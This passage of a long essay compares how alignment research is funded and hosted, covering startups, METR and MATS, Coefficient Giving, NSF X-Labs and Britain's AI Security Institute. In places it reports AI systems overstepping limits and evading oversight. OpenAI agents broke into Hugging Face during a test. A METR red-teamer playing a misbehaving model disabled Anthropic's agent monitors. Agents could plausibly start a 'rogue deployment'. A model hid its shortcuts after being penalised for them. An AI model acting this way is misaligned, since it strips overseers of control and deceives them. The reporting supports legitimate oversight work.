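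The plan may not last. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said he saw some value in releasing AI gradually, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. Meta had tried to buy the company earlier that year. Sutskever refused, but Gross left to join Meta.

### The argument for more alignment startups

The consultancy AE Studio makes the best-known case for these startups in *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*. It has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it also uses the essay to advertise its consulting and invite investors to contact it.

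The essay's main argument is that many people who would never donate to alignment research will invest in it. The sums invested support this. Goodfire's $150 million would have paid for about 260 average NSF research grants, and Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion is about three times what NSF spent on all its AI work in 2025. The essay also predicts that successful startups will create rich founders and employees who may later fund other projects. This has happened in other parts of the technology industry.

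Startups can also move quickly, because a founder needs to convince only a few investors, while a professor may wait months for a panel's decision and more months for the money. AE Studio argues that many teams trying different ideas will do better than one central plan, because nobody knows how to solve alignment. Investors could pay for risky experiments that established organisations avoid.

Its more original argument is that startups get clearer feedback than people working on the whole alignment problem, who may not be able to tell whether they are making progress. A startup works on a smaller problem and can learn from its customers whether its solution works. For example, a business will soon notice if its monitoring tool misses an agent that deletes company files.

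AE Studio concedes in a footnote that selling alignment research ties researchers' work to what society believes about a problem rather than to the problem itself. For example, a monitor that catches careless agents but misses deceptive ones could still satisfy every customer for years.

### Where customers and investors pull the research

The most common objection is that startups drift towards work that sells. Goodfire now puts much of its effort into using interpretability to train models, which it calls "intentional design". Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire*, a weak source, reports a debate among safety researchers about whether this makes interpretability less useful as an independent check. A model trained to look good to an interpretability tool might learn to fool it, much as Google's model learned to hide its shortcuts after the accidental penalty. This is only an analogy, because the penalty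 affected the model's written reasoning, not its internals.

Goodfire's advertising also emphasizes general usefulness. Its *Understand and debug your AI model* promotes a method that costs about a ninetieth as much per correction as having a language model judge the output, and another that produced about 30 percent more usable candidate materials. Revenue from such products may fund alignment research, as search advertising funds research at Google, but the research then depends on managers choosing to fund it.

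Investors' need for growth makes this harder to resist. Suppose someone who bought shares at Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation hopes for ten times their money. Even if Goodfire issues no more shares, it would have to become worth $12.5 billion. If buyers value it at ten times its yearly revenue, it would need $1.25 billion a year in sales. Employing all 600 technical safety researchers in McAleese's count at $400,000 each would cost $240 million a year, about a fifth of that, so most of Goodfire's revenue would probably have to come from outside alignment.

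Testers have a more direct conflict of interest when they sell to the companies they test. Apollo offers its monitoring products first to companies at the forefront of developing or using AI agents, including developers whose models it examines, so it could lose a customer by writing a harsh report.

Pollution control in India provides good evidence that this matters. Factories in Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show the effect of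 payment alone. AI testers also have a public reputation to protect. But a shared fund that chose and paid testers would be an obvious thing to try.

Finally, a frontier company may buy the startup, which is a real risk given OpenAI's interest in Goodfire. The startup's tools would then reach the most capable models immediately, which could be good for safety. But the buyer could also stop selling the tools to rivals, and the researchers would need its permission to publish.

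AE Studio also argues that a few alignment startups would barely speed up AI development, because so many more people already work on capability. In its survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70 percent disagreed that research should stop merely because it might also advance capability, though the survey does not test whether they are right.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

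Goodfire and Apollo are public benefit corporations, and supporters say this status protects them against these pressures. When it incorporates, such a company must define the social good it will pursue (Fortune, 2025), but it can define that good quite broadly.

The details depend on the state. In Delaware, whose law many American startups choose, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the stated benefit and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. They must report to shareholders on this at least every two years but don't have to publish the report. Users and other researchers can't sue over how the directors strike the balance. Only shareholders can, and they generally need to own at least 2 percent of the shares. Courts will usually accept a decision by directors who informed themselves and had no personal stake in it.

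The law therefore lets directors put alignment first but rarely requires them to. This freedom matters most when the company is sold. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can refuse to sell it, but once they decide to sell for cash, they must generally seek the best price. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to accept a lower offer from a buyer who promises to keep publishing.

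Shareholders can also vote to give up public benefit status. Elon Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and had removed the public benefit language from its charter by May 2024, according to Sacra's *xAI Ends Public Benefit Status*. The status also doesn't guarantee good treatment of safety staff. OpenAI adopted it in October 2025 and fired its three safety researchers a year later.

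Some startups have added stronger protections. Apollo reserves the third and sixth seats on its board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. The first such director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who left over safety concerns. But these directors can be outvoted, since they hold one of the three seats now and would hold two of six on a larger board. Luthien, another AI safety startup, created a similar seat but has put off filling it and set no deadline. Its founders hold shares with seven times the usual votes, which protects the mission for as long as they care about it and keep control.

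None of these arrangements requires a startup to publish its research. A founder who wants a result to stay available after a sale can release it beforehand under a licence the buyer can't withdraw.

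## Nonprofits that live on grants

Apollo Research became a company partly because it thought a nonprofit would grow too slowly. METR, which also tests frontier models, has remained a nonprofit and lives almost entirely on donations. MATS, another nonprofit, trains new researchers. Neither METR nor MATS has products to sell or investors to repay. But METR can do its most valuable work only when AI companies agree to it, and one funder, Coefficient Giving, pays for much of the research at nonprofits.

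### How METR pays for its work

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and started METR inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit known for theoretical research. METR became independent at the end of 2023 and now studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents.

METR says its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative based at TED), individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, several foundations and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and no longer accepts gifts from people who work at frontier companies. In 2025 Barnes wrote that such gifts were acceptable if they made up less than half of METR's funding and didn't come from senior decision-makers.

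METR accepts free use of the companies' models, and Barnes listed this among METR's conflicting incentives. In one 2026 investigation at OpenAI, METR used the equivalent of about $400,000 in model access at list prices, which OpenAI covered. A company could end this free access after a harsh report.

Money is not METR's main problem at present. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. That would last almost three years if each of its 35 people cost $700,000 a year, including equipment, though METR wants to grow, which would use it up sooner.

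### What the companies let METR see

METR got its widest access so far in a pilot that covered February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but it didn't think the agents could have kept one running against a serious effort to shut it down.

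METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses the terms of its pilot. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. But they could remove any private information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the information highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the pilot silently before approving the use of its information. This is worse than the situation with unpublished antidepressant trials, because Turner and colleagues could at least find those trials on the FDA's list.

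METR also wrote that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little effect on its conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions. Its openness makes them easier to trust, but readers can't tell how much information was withheld.

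Access also requires secrecy. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the companies but leaves fewer colleagues to check the work.

Some METR staff have worked inside the companies. One spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors its AI agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the researcher, acting as a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. In October METR published a similar study of OpenAI's monitors, done with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that specialises in control (keeping misaligned AI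 from doing harm).

At least one company has continued to give METR access after METR criticised it. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that the risks from automated AI research were low. METR (2026) did not think the company's report "adequately supports its conclusion", partly because it relied on a small, poorly framed staff survey. Anthropic still let METR review two sections of its next risk report.

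### The Hugging Face investigation

METR had much less freedom when it investigated an actual failure. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI then invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood to study what the agents had done. According to Platformer, they spent six days on the investigation and wrote a 91-page report, and OpenAI had no obligation to give them access.

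The investigators could examine only one week of the agents' activity, which had begun earlier and continued afterwards. They couldn't question the model behind most of it because OpenAI had blocked access to that model, even for its own researchers. Because they had so little time, they relied on another OpenAI model to read the records, and its descriptions of the agents' behaviour were sometimes too favourable. OpenAI did let them return twice when the first data proved inadequate.

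The Decoder reported that METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. In a September letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote that he was troubled by reports that the company had restricted the audit. The public still learned far more from the investigation than it would have from a company statement, but OpenAI decided what the investigators could ask.

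Without the companies' consent, METR could still buy access to released models, measure what they can do and criticise published safety reports, but it couldn't test models before release or study how a company supervises its own agents. An earlier METR post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, lists the companies' willingness to grant access among the things outside testing would depend on.

A law could change this. X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI told the Illinois Senate it supported mandatory outside safety audits. Such a law would help METR only if it gave auditors a right to see internal models and records. Even then, a company that chose its own auditor could prefer a lenient one.

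### How MATS trains researchers

MATS pairs aspiring alignment researchers with experienced ones for about three months. The mentors work at frontier companies, universities, other nonprofits and government bodies, and usually keep those jobs. They propose research topics and help choose the fellows. MATS provides a stipend, an office, computing power and a manager who helps keep each project on track. It also extends some projects by six months or more.

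Fellows whose mentors work at a frontier company usually have to use models available to outsiders. They get the mentor's judgment about which questions are worth asking, but not the private training records that Google and Anthropic used in their studies.

Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, a weak source, reports that MATS takes more than 100 fellows a year and that 78 percent of its alumni work in alignment. That percentage doesn't show how many of them MATS brought into the field, because applicants are already keen and some would have entered it without MATS.

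In the conference study described earlier, MATS ranked first among the organisations credited with leading safety papers, with 48 papers compared with 46 for Mila and 42 for Google DeepMind. The counting rule helped MATS. The study credited a company with leading a paper only if the company's own researchers led it, but it counted a training programme as the host even if the paper mentioned the programme only in its acknowledgements.

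If a doctoral student spends a summer at MATS, writes a paper with a DeepMind mentor and thanks MATS at the end, the paper counts for MATS. But the research question may have come from DeepMind, and a university normally pays the student's salary. When the team instead counted every paper with any author from an organisation, the companies ranked highest, with 107 papers for DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

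The rule is reasonable because a count of affiliations would often miss the programme that paid for the work. But MATS leads Mila by just two papers, and the team missed some affiliations, so the exact ranking means little. MATS led about 2 percent of all the safety papers, which is still a lot for an organisation whose researchers mostly stay for less than a year.

Short stays suit small experiments better than theoretical work that develops slowly. Because researchers soon leave, other employers get most of the benefit of their training. Companies contribute their researchers' time as mentors, and Anthropic runs its own fellowship, but donors pay for much of the rest.

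### One funder far ahead of the others

Researchers thanked Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025, in 120 of the conference papers. They thanked the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving dominates philanthropic funding for alignment but not the whole field, since the 120 papers are only about 5 percent of the safety papers.

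Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and efforts to enlarge the field grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. The expected total is more than NSF spent on AI of every kind in 2025, although Coefficient Giving may pay out a commitment over several years.

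Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood is to get more than $70 million over two years. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him to start an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

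This speed gives a few people great influence over what the field studies. In 2025 Coefficient Giving invited proposals in 21 research areas and expected to spend about $40 million on them, according to Longterm Wiki (2026). A researcher with a different idea could apply elsewhere, but the other philanthropic funders are much smaller. Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting some good proposals, partly because it wants to concentrate on the work it considers most important.

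A dominant funder can also support subjects that others neglect. Redwood did pioneering work on control, a subject that few conference papers cover. A committee of professors might have been slower to support it. But if Coefficient Giving's staff misjudge a promising subject, there may be nobody else to fund it.

Dependence on one funder also makes nonprofits fragile. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, received a three-year, $68 million renewal from Coefficient Giving, or about $23 million a year. It lists other funders, but few of them could replace that much if Coefficient Giving stopped paying. All the organisations that Coefficient Giving supports could also lose money at once.

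The charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX quickly became a major source of money for AI safety, but the exchange collapsed in November 2022. Some organisations never received grants they had expected. The Alignment Research Center, which then housed METR, decided to return $1.25 million it had already received.

### When AI companies' shares pay their critics

Good Ventures also owns shares in Anthropic. Bass (2026) claimed on X that these shares had risen in value from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion and made up most of the foundation's portfolio. His figures are unconfirmed. He argued that, because of this stake, the groups the foundation supports can't risk harming Anthropic.

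Bass overstates his case when he describes METR as being on Anthropic's payroll. METR's donor list names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, although the list is incomplete, and METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning. But Bass is right that people move between these organisations. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, used to work at Open Philanthropy.

His worry about the funder is harder to dismiss. If he is roughly right about the shares, a 10 percent fall in Anthropic's value would cost Good Ventures $770 million, more than twice what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. A nonprofit's managers could go easy on Anthropic without being told to, because they could work out what might upset a donor. The bias could also make them harsher on Anthropic's rivals. There is no good evidence of either effect, but outsiders would have trouble detecting one.

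More money from AI companies' shares is probably coming. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away most of their equity, and many employees own shares that a public listing would make easier to sell. Coefficient Giving says it is expanding its grantees partly to prepare for a possible wave of new donations, though it doesn't know their size or timing.

The OpenAI Foundation could become another large donor. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, this nonprofit kept control of the company and received a stake of about 26 percent, then worth roughly $130 billion. It promised $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI, but gave no separate figure for alignment. A nonprofit that tests OpenAI's models and takes this money would depend on the body that controls OpenAI.

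METR avoids this by refusing such gifts. Epoch AI, by contrast, has contracts with large AI companies, including Google. It also built a mathematics test for AI with OpenAI's money, and admitted in January 2025 that it should have been more open about OpenAI's role.

If nonprofits refused all money from company employees, the field would lose donations from some of the richest people who care about alignment. One Anthropic employee has argued that owning shares barely affects their decisions and that the good the money can do outweighs the conflict of interest. Shares may barely affect some donors' decisions, but the public has no way to check this.

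Donors could reduce the conflict by selling their shares before giving and letting an independent body choose the recipients. A recipient might still hope for another gift, so a single large endowment would be safer than annual grants. A nonprofit that spent 4 percent of a $500 million endowment each year would have an annual budget of $20 million for as long as the endowment kept its value.

### Do nonprofits make good hosts?

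The best argument for nonprofits is that they can work on problems no customer will pay to solve. Redwood Research didn't need a product to justify its work on AI control, and no sales team can move METR's researchers to a more urgent project. Donors can be as demanding as customers, but those who give because they worry about AI are more likely to accept an unwelcome result.

Nonprofits can also hire quickly because they do not have to wait for a university's annual recruitment season, and they can hire people without doctorates. They can publish most of their work, except where they have promised a company confidentiality or, like MIRI, fear that their findings will help others build dangerous AI.

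The largest testers have mostly answered criticism of lower nonprofit pay by matching company salaries. METR offers up to $503,000 a year, according to a Business Insider report relayed by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI companies. Smaller nonprofits can rarely pay close to that much. Nonprofits also can't offer shares, which at a fast-growing company can be worth more than the salary.

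Barnes argues that METR has to pay well because AI companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models. People who understand those details could usually work at the companies instead. Nonprofit testing is therefore expensive, and donors have to give more as companies raise their offers.

Short grants remain a problem. Redwood's two years of funding and Epoch's three are long for the field, but no longer than an ordinary NSF grant. When a grant runs out, a nonprofit researcher may lose their job, while a university usually keeps paying a professor's salary.

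Nonprofits also face less peer review than universities. METR publishes most of its assessments on its own website, and its donors don't need a panel of scientists to approve a grant. Ordinary peer review would often be too slow for tests of models that developers will replace within months. But a nonprofit could pay outside experts to check its most important findings in a week or two, then publish their comments.

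### Does the field need more organisations?

Marius Hobbhahn argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that the field was wasting talent. He had just founded Apollo Research and admitted he was biased. Based only on Apollo's applicants and the people other organisations had turned away, he guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable people as positions. The lower figure covered people who could contribute within a month, and the higher one covered those who would need up to six months and good mentoring.

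He thought existing organisations weren't growing fast enough to hire these people, and that working alone on small grants didn't suit most of them, especially those with families. The field would lose little even if more than half of the new organisations failed, because their staff could move to another organisation and many would otherwise have done no alignment work. He suggested that funders give groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for a trial year.

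Hobbhahn also compared alignment to the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, and the Apollo programme, which employed 400,000. The field would have to grow tenfold every five years to reach that size from a few hundred researchers by 2040, and he preferred tenfold every two. At McAleese's estimate of 21 percent a year, growing tenfold takes about twelve years. The comparison is a weak guide to how many researchers alignment needs, because most workers on the Manhattan Project built and ran factories.

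One objection is that the field lacks good research plans and people to lead them, rather than organisations. Hobbhahn replied that people learn to lead by trying, and that a new group could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work. Another objection is that a few exceptional researchers produce most of the progress. He answered that nobody can reliably identify them in advance and that they do better with a team. He gave more weight to the danger that a new organisation might speed up AI development, as he thought OpenAI had after an early grant from Open Philanthropy. But few small nonprofits could afford to train a frontier model.

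The shortage of money has eased since 2023. Coefficient Giving now sees more promising projects than people to work on them. It has started Project Tailwind to find founders for new organisations, including at frontier companies. Barnes told Business Insider that METR can raise the money it needs but can't find enough researchers.

She is looking for people who can test a frontier model with little supervision, while many of the applicants Hobbhahn described needed months of training. MATS can help turn them into the researchers METR wants, but it needs experienced mentors, whom METR, the companies and any new organisation are also trying to hire. New groups would ease the shortage if their founders became mentors, but could worsen it if each group took a good mentor away from research to raise money and manage an office.

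Each new testing group would also need its own agreement with the companies. Companies that restrict METR are unlikely to open their internal systems to ten smaller groups, so a new nonprofit would probably find it easier to start with theory or experiments on open models.

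## Government-funded labs outside universities

Many alignment nonprofits depend on a single philanthropic funder, and public money could make them less fragile. Governments have usually sent research money to universities, but the United States and Britain now spend some of it elsewhere. The US National Science Foundation plans to use its X-Labs programme to fund independent research organisations, which are full-time research teams that belong to neither a university nor a company that sells products. Britain's AI Security Institute is a research body inside government that also gives grants to outside researchers. So far only the British programme has paid for alignment research.

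### From Watney's proposal to X-Labs

X-Labs takes its name and much of its design from Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the American think tank Institute for Progress. In *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, he proposed 20 labs, funded by moving money within existing federal science budgets. He raised the number to 25 in August 2025, in the Institute for Progress' *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*. Each would get $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years, and at most 70 percent could renew for a second term.

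Watney argued that ordinary grants suit a professor with a few students and a well-defined project, but work badly for a large team of scientists and engineers who may need to change direction as they learn. He wanted public money to fund some of the kind of long-term research that Bell Labs used to do, since much of it produces public goods.

He proposed separate awards for different kinds of work. One would let excellent scientists pursue open-ended basic research, and another would pay a team to remove a particular obstacle, such as a missing dataset or tool.

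NSF's version is much closer to the award for removing obstacles. In December 2025 it announced the programme as Tech Labs. It wanted teams to go beyond publications and datasets and develop technology "ready for private investment to scale and deploy" (NSF, 2025). Watney welcomed the size and flexibility of the awards, but said he would love to see the model applied to more basic research (Zhang, *NSF to Issue Large, 'Flexible' Grants to Nontraditional Teams*, 2025).

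In May 2026 NSF renamed the programme X-Labs and promised $1.5 billion over ten years. Under NSF's call for proposals, a team first gets up to $1.5 million for nine to twelve months of planning. If NSF approves the plan, the team gets up to $50 million a year for two to three years, and NSF may then renew the award. By that stage the team must control its own budget, hiring, salaries and patents without needing a parent institution's approval. NSF later said these conditions were "not a set of bright-line rules".

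In *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*, Mervis reports that NSF planned to give perhaps half a dozen labs up to $300 million each over six years. Five labs funded at that maximum would use up the whole $1.5 billion. The same money would support 25 labs for six years at $10 million a year each.

### No X-Lab for alignment so far

NSF had announced no X-Labs awards by early December 2026. It had hoped to choose teams in the first half of the year, but the first proposals weren't due until July. The planning phase was to start in December, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*.

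NSF's five topics are scientific instruments, quantum systems, the functions of proteins and genomes, energy-efficient computing, and AI for robots and other physical systems. None is alignment, but the robotics topic comes closest. The University of Colorado's *NSF X-Labs Initiative*, a summary for the university's researchers, mentions human-robot interaction and data that would prepare robots to deal with people. A team studying whether robots do what people intend might qualify under that topic, but a team studying language models would have no topic to apply under.

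NSF could still add alignment, since it asked the public to suggest further topics by 30 October. Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, helped set up the federal centre for AI standards now called CAISSI (Ruiz, *A New Model for Science Funding*, 2026), so he presumably knows the subject.

Alignment would fit NSF's rules awkwardly even if it had a topic of its own. NSF excludes technologies that already attract substantial investment from industry or venture capital, which might rule out interpretability now that Goodfire has raised $150 million. Theoretical work attracts hardly any investors, but a proof isn't the "platform technology" that NSF wants. Shared tools for testing AI models would fit better, unless NSF considered them mainly a testbed, which it also excludes.

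### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023, building on a task force that had £100 million in initial funding. The institute tests frontier models, sometimes before release, and does its own research on alignment and control. According to its *The Alignment Project*, it has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has priority access to top models. An X-Lab would have to negotiate such access. But the institute, like METR, depends on the companies' cooperation, because British law doesn't require them to give it access.

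The institute funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which it launched in 2025. The first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The average grant was about £450,000, close to the total value of an average NSF grant. The first 60 projects came from eight countries, according to the British government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026).

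Researchers can also get computing support and advice from the institute's alignment team. DIGIT reported that the computing support at launch included up to £5 million in cloud credits. The credits help with experiments on open models or paid access to private ones, but they don't let researchers look inside a private model.

The project's priority questions are broad, and include how to design AI systems that don't attempt dangerous actions and how to stop such actions if a system does attempt them. There is room for theory as well as experiments, and the advisory board includes Shafi Goldwasser, a leading theoretical computer scientist. Private funders also offer to invest in commercial solutions, but applicants don't need a product to get a grant.

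The money comes from British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, several philanthropic and private funds, and four companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Such a fund lets companies share the cost of research that none of them would pay for alone, and governments can contribute because the research also benefits everyone else. But contributions are voluntary, so companies can still free-ride. Google, for example, is not listed as a funder but can use whatever the researchers publish.

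Company money also creates a conflict of interest. The advisory board includes a Google DeepMind researcher and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. With more than a dozen funders, each company probably has less influence than it would over a grant it paid for alone. Still, someone planning to show that OpenAI's safety methods fail might reasonably prefer other funding.

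The institute publishes research papers, and in 2024 it released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. It also runs a Challenge Fund that gives universities and nonprofits grants of £50,000 to £200,000, with some terms set individually in each grant agreement. A university researcher studying an open model can probably publish as freely as with any other grant. Publishing is harder for the institute's own testers when their results depend on a company's confidential information.

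It is unclear how long the Alignment Project will last. In February 2026 the government promised a second round for that summer. The institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher who hired someone on a first-round grant can't count on a second grant to keep paying that person.

### Salaries, engineers and results nobody buys

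A public lab can pay more than a university without matching a frontier company. An X-Lab team would set its own salaries, without having to follow a university's pay scale. If each person cost $400,000 a year, a $10 million award would pay for 25 people and a $50 million award for 125. The larger team would be about a fifth of the number of people McAleese estimates work full-time in technical AI safety.

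Higher pay may not keep the most sought-after researchers at government-funded labs. Geoffrey Irving was the AI Security Institute's chief scientist when it launched the Alignment Project. He now leads Resolution, which has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, more than four times what the Alignment Project awarded in its first round.

A public lab could also employ engineers long enough to build and maintain research tools. Doctoral students write much of the software in a university group and then leave, and the next student may find it easier to start again. Watney argues that permanent scientists and engineers would preserve the knowledge that departing students take with them. The benefit would probably be greatest in interpretability and testing, where researchers depend much more than theorists do on reliable software that works on many models.

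A government can pay for research that nobody would buy, such as tests with unwelcome results. The AI Security Institute can do this because it has no investors. An X-Lab would have less freedom because NSF wants its technology to attract private investment eventually. It would need a plan for who will use the technology and pay for it, and that plan is hard to write when the research produces a warning that a popular product is unsafe.

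### Milestones are hard to write for alignment

An X-Lab would get most of its money by meeting milestones. NSF requires these to be quantitative, with clear criteria for success, and pays only after the team meets them. This could work well for developing a new microscope, but an alignment team could meet its target without solving the problem.

Suppose a lab promises NSF that it will bring a model's blackmail rate on a published test below 1 percent. It could probably do this by training the model on similar situations, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lab would earn its payment, but NSF would have learned little about how the model behaves in other situations.

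A better milestone would have a second team train hidden flaws into ten models and require the lab to find at least nine without being told what they were. This would be much harder to game, though planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise by accident. Milestones for theory are even more difficult to set, because nobody can honestly promise to prove an unknown theorem within 18 months.

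NSF lets teams renegotiate milestones and doesn't expect even good teams to meet all of them. It also makes smaller payments for regular reports, but doesn't intend these to cover all the salaries at a large lab. A team that pursued a hard question for two years without a measurable result might therefore have to lay people off. The Alignment Project suits such questions better because researchers can propose their own projects within its broad priorities.

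### Political control

A lab outside a university can still depend on the government. An X-Lab's leaders could choose their methods and staff, but NSF chooses the topics, favouring areas where it considers American competitiveness a priority. R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund generational breakthrough* notes that the first topics match the administration's priorities, while the administration's 2027 budget request would cut NSF's basic AI research by 32 percent. NSF has also lost its governing board, which was a check on sudden changes.

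Citizenship rules would limit whom an alignment lab could hire. Citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea can't hold senior positions in an X-Lab, even if they are also citizens of another country. They can take less senior jobs, but an experienced researcher would have little reason to accept one.

British politicians also influence their institute's work. In 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept working on alignment, and the Alignment Project began a few months later. But a future minister could drop alignment just as quickly. The institute is also part of the department that tries to attract investment from AI companies, so a very critical report on a major investor could be awkward for the department's ministers.

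A government can redirect an institute with a single budget more easily than a grant system, where it would have to cut many separate groups one by one. Grants therefore protect researchers somewhat better, but the hold on funding to four American universities shows that this protection is limited.

### Did X-Labs take money from universities?

In June 2026 the head of a unit in NSF's mathematics and physical sciences directorate told programme managers that their budget would fall 30 percent from about $260 million. Mervis reported that hundreds of basic science programmes were losing 20 to 30 percent or more, and that unnamed sources suspected NSF was freeing up money for X-Labs. NSF's 2026 budget had contained no money for X-Labs, according to van Deelen (2026) in *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets by Up to 30%*.

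Supporters dispute this. FAS's *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* says X-Labs uses the technology directorate's own budget and accounts for only about 2 percent of NSF's research spending. The essay's author helped promote the idea of independent research organisations, so he isn't neutral, but his 2 percent figure is about right. Spread evenly over ten years, $1.5 billion is $150 million a year, or 2 percent of NSF's research account.

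X-Labs may have drawn on money that used to support university research, even if the technology directorate funds it entirely, because that directorate grew while the six traditional directorates lost $860 million. At $150 million a year, X-Labs can't account for most of that cut, though it could account for more if NSF set aside several years of its funding at once.

### How university scientists responded

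University scientists were fairly hopeful at first. Inna Vishik, a physicist at the University of California, Davis, told The Scientist that she admired the plan to connect universities, industry and national laboratories. She also hoped it wouldn't "cannibalize" NSF's broad support for basic science. Freddy Nguyen, a physician-scientist at MIT who has co-founded a company, welcomed the extra help turning research into products.

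Reactions were harsher after the cuts. The physicist Neal Lane, a former NSF director, called X-Labs a "terrible idea" in Physics World's *National Science Foundation's X-Labs initiative draws fire as 'terrible idea'*. He thought the administration was cutting as much basic research as it could to pay for an experiment. Julia Phillips, a former member of NSF's board, objected to the cuts and the programme's applied focus. According to Physics World, most critics did not object to the concept but worried that it might harm basic research.

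The economist Pierre Azoulay, who studied how NIH grants lead to company patents, also questioned the idea of large independent institutes. In an essay in Science, he accepted that grants waste researchers' time but argued that such institutes would create their own hierarchies and concentrate power in fewer hands. A scientist with a grant can look for another funder or move to another university, while one who falls out with the head of an institute may have to leave the project.

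He also worried about graduate education, which grants help fund. Watney considers it an advantage that his labs would rely on full-time staff instead of students. That may be true for a single lab, but the lab would still need to hire people trained elsewhere. If public money moved from universities to independent labs, alignment research could gain experienced engineers for a few years and then run short of new researchers. A lab could reduce this risk by funding doctoral students at partner universities, which NSF's rules seem to allow through subcontracts.

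Despite their doubts, universities are competing for the money. The University of Colorado has held internal competitions to choose which X-Labs proposals to submit, because NSF accepts at most two per organisation on each topic. A university can host a team during the planning phase but must then let the team run itself. It may lose some of its best researchers, since an X-Lab's leaders normally have to work there full-time.

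## Matching kinds of alignment research to hosts

Universities and independent labs now compete for the same federal money, so it matters which research each does best. The table compares the hosts on the five questions asked at the start. It includes Bell Labs and drug research for comparison, though neither involved alignment research.

| Host | Who pays | Who picks the questions | Access to the technology | Who can hold back results | How long the money lasts |
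|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American universities | Mainly NSF; also donors and companies | Professors, within what reviewers will fund | Open models | Almost nobody | About three years per grant; longer for tenured salaries |
| Bell Labs | Telephone customers | Managers, in broad terms | The whole telephone network | AT&T | Almost sixty years |
| Frontier companies | The company | Its leaders | Training data, records and unreleased models | The company | As long as its leaders want |
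| Drug research | Governments, then investors and large companies | Scientists early on, companies later | Laboratories, then trial patients | Trial sponsors, within reporting rules | Grants at first, then 20-year patents |
| Startups | Investors and customers | Founders, with sales in mind | Open models, or customers' models by contract | The startup and its customers | Until the money runs out or a buyer appears |
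| METR and MATS | Donors | Staff at METR, mentors at MATS | Whatever companies allow | The nonprofit; companies can remove private information | Mostly two or three years |
| X-Labs | NSF | NSF picks the topics, the lab its methods | A lab would have to negotiate it | Unclear, since no lab exists yet | Two to three years, renewable |
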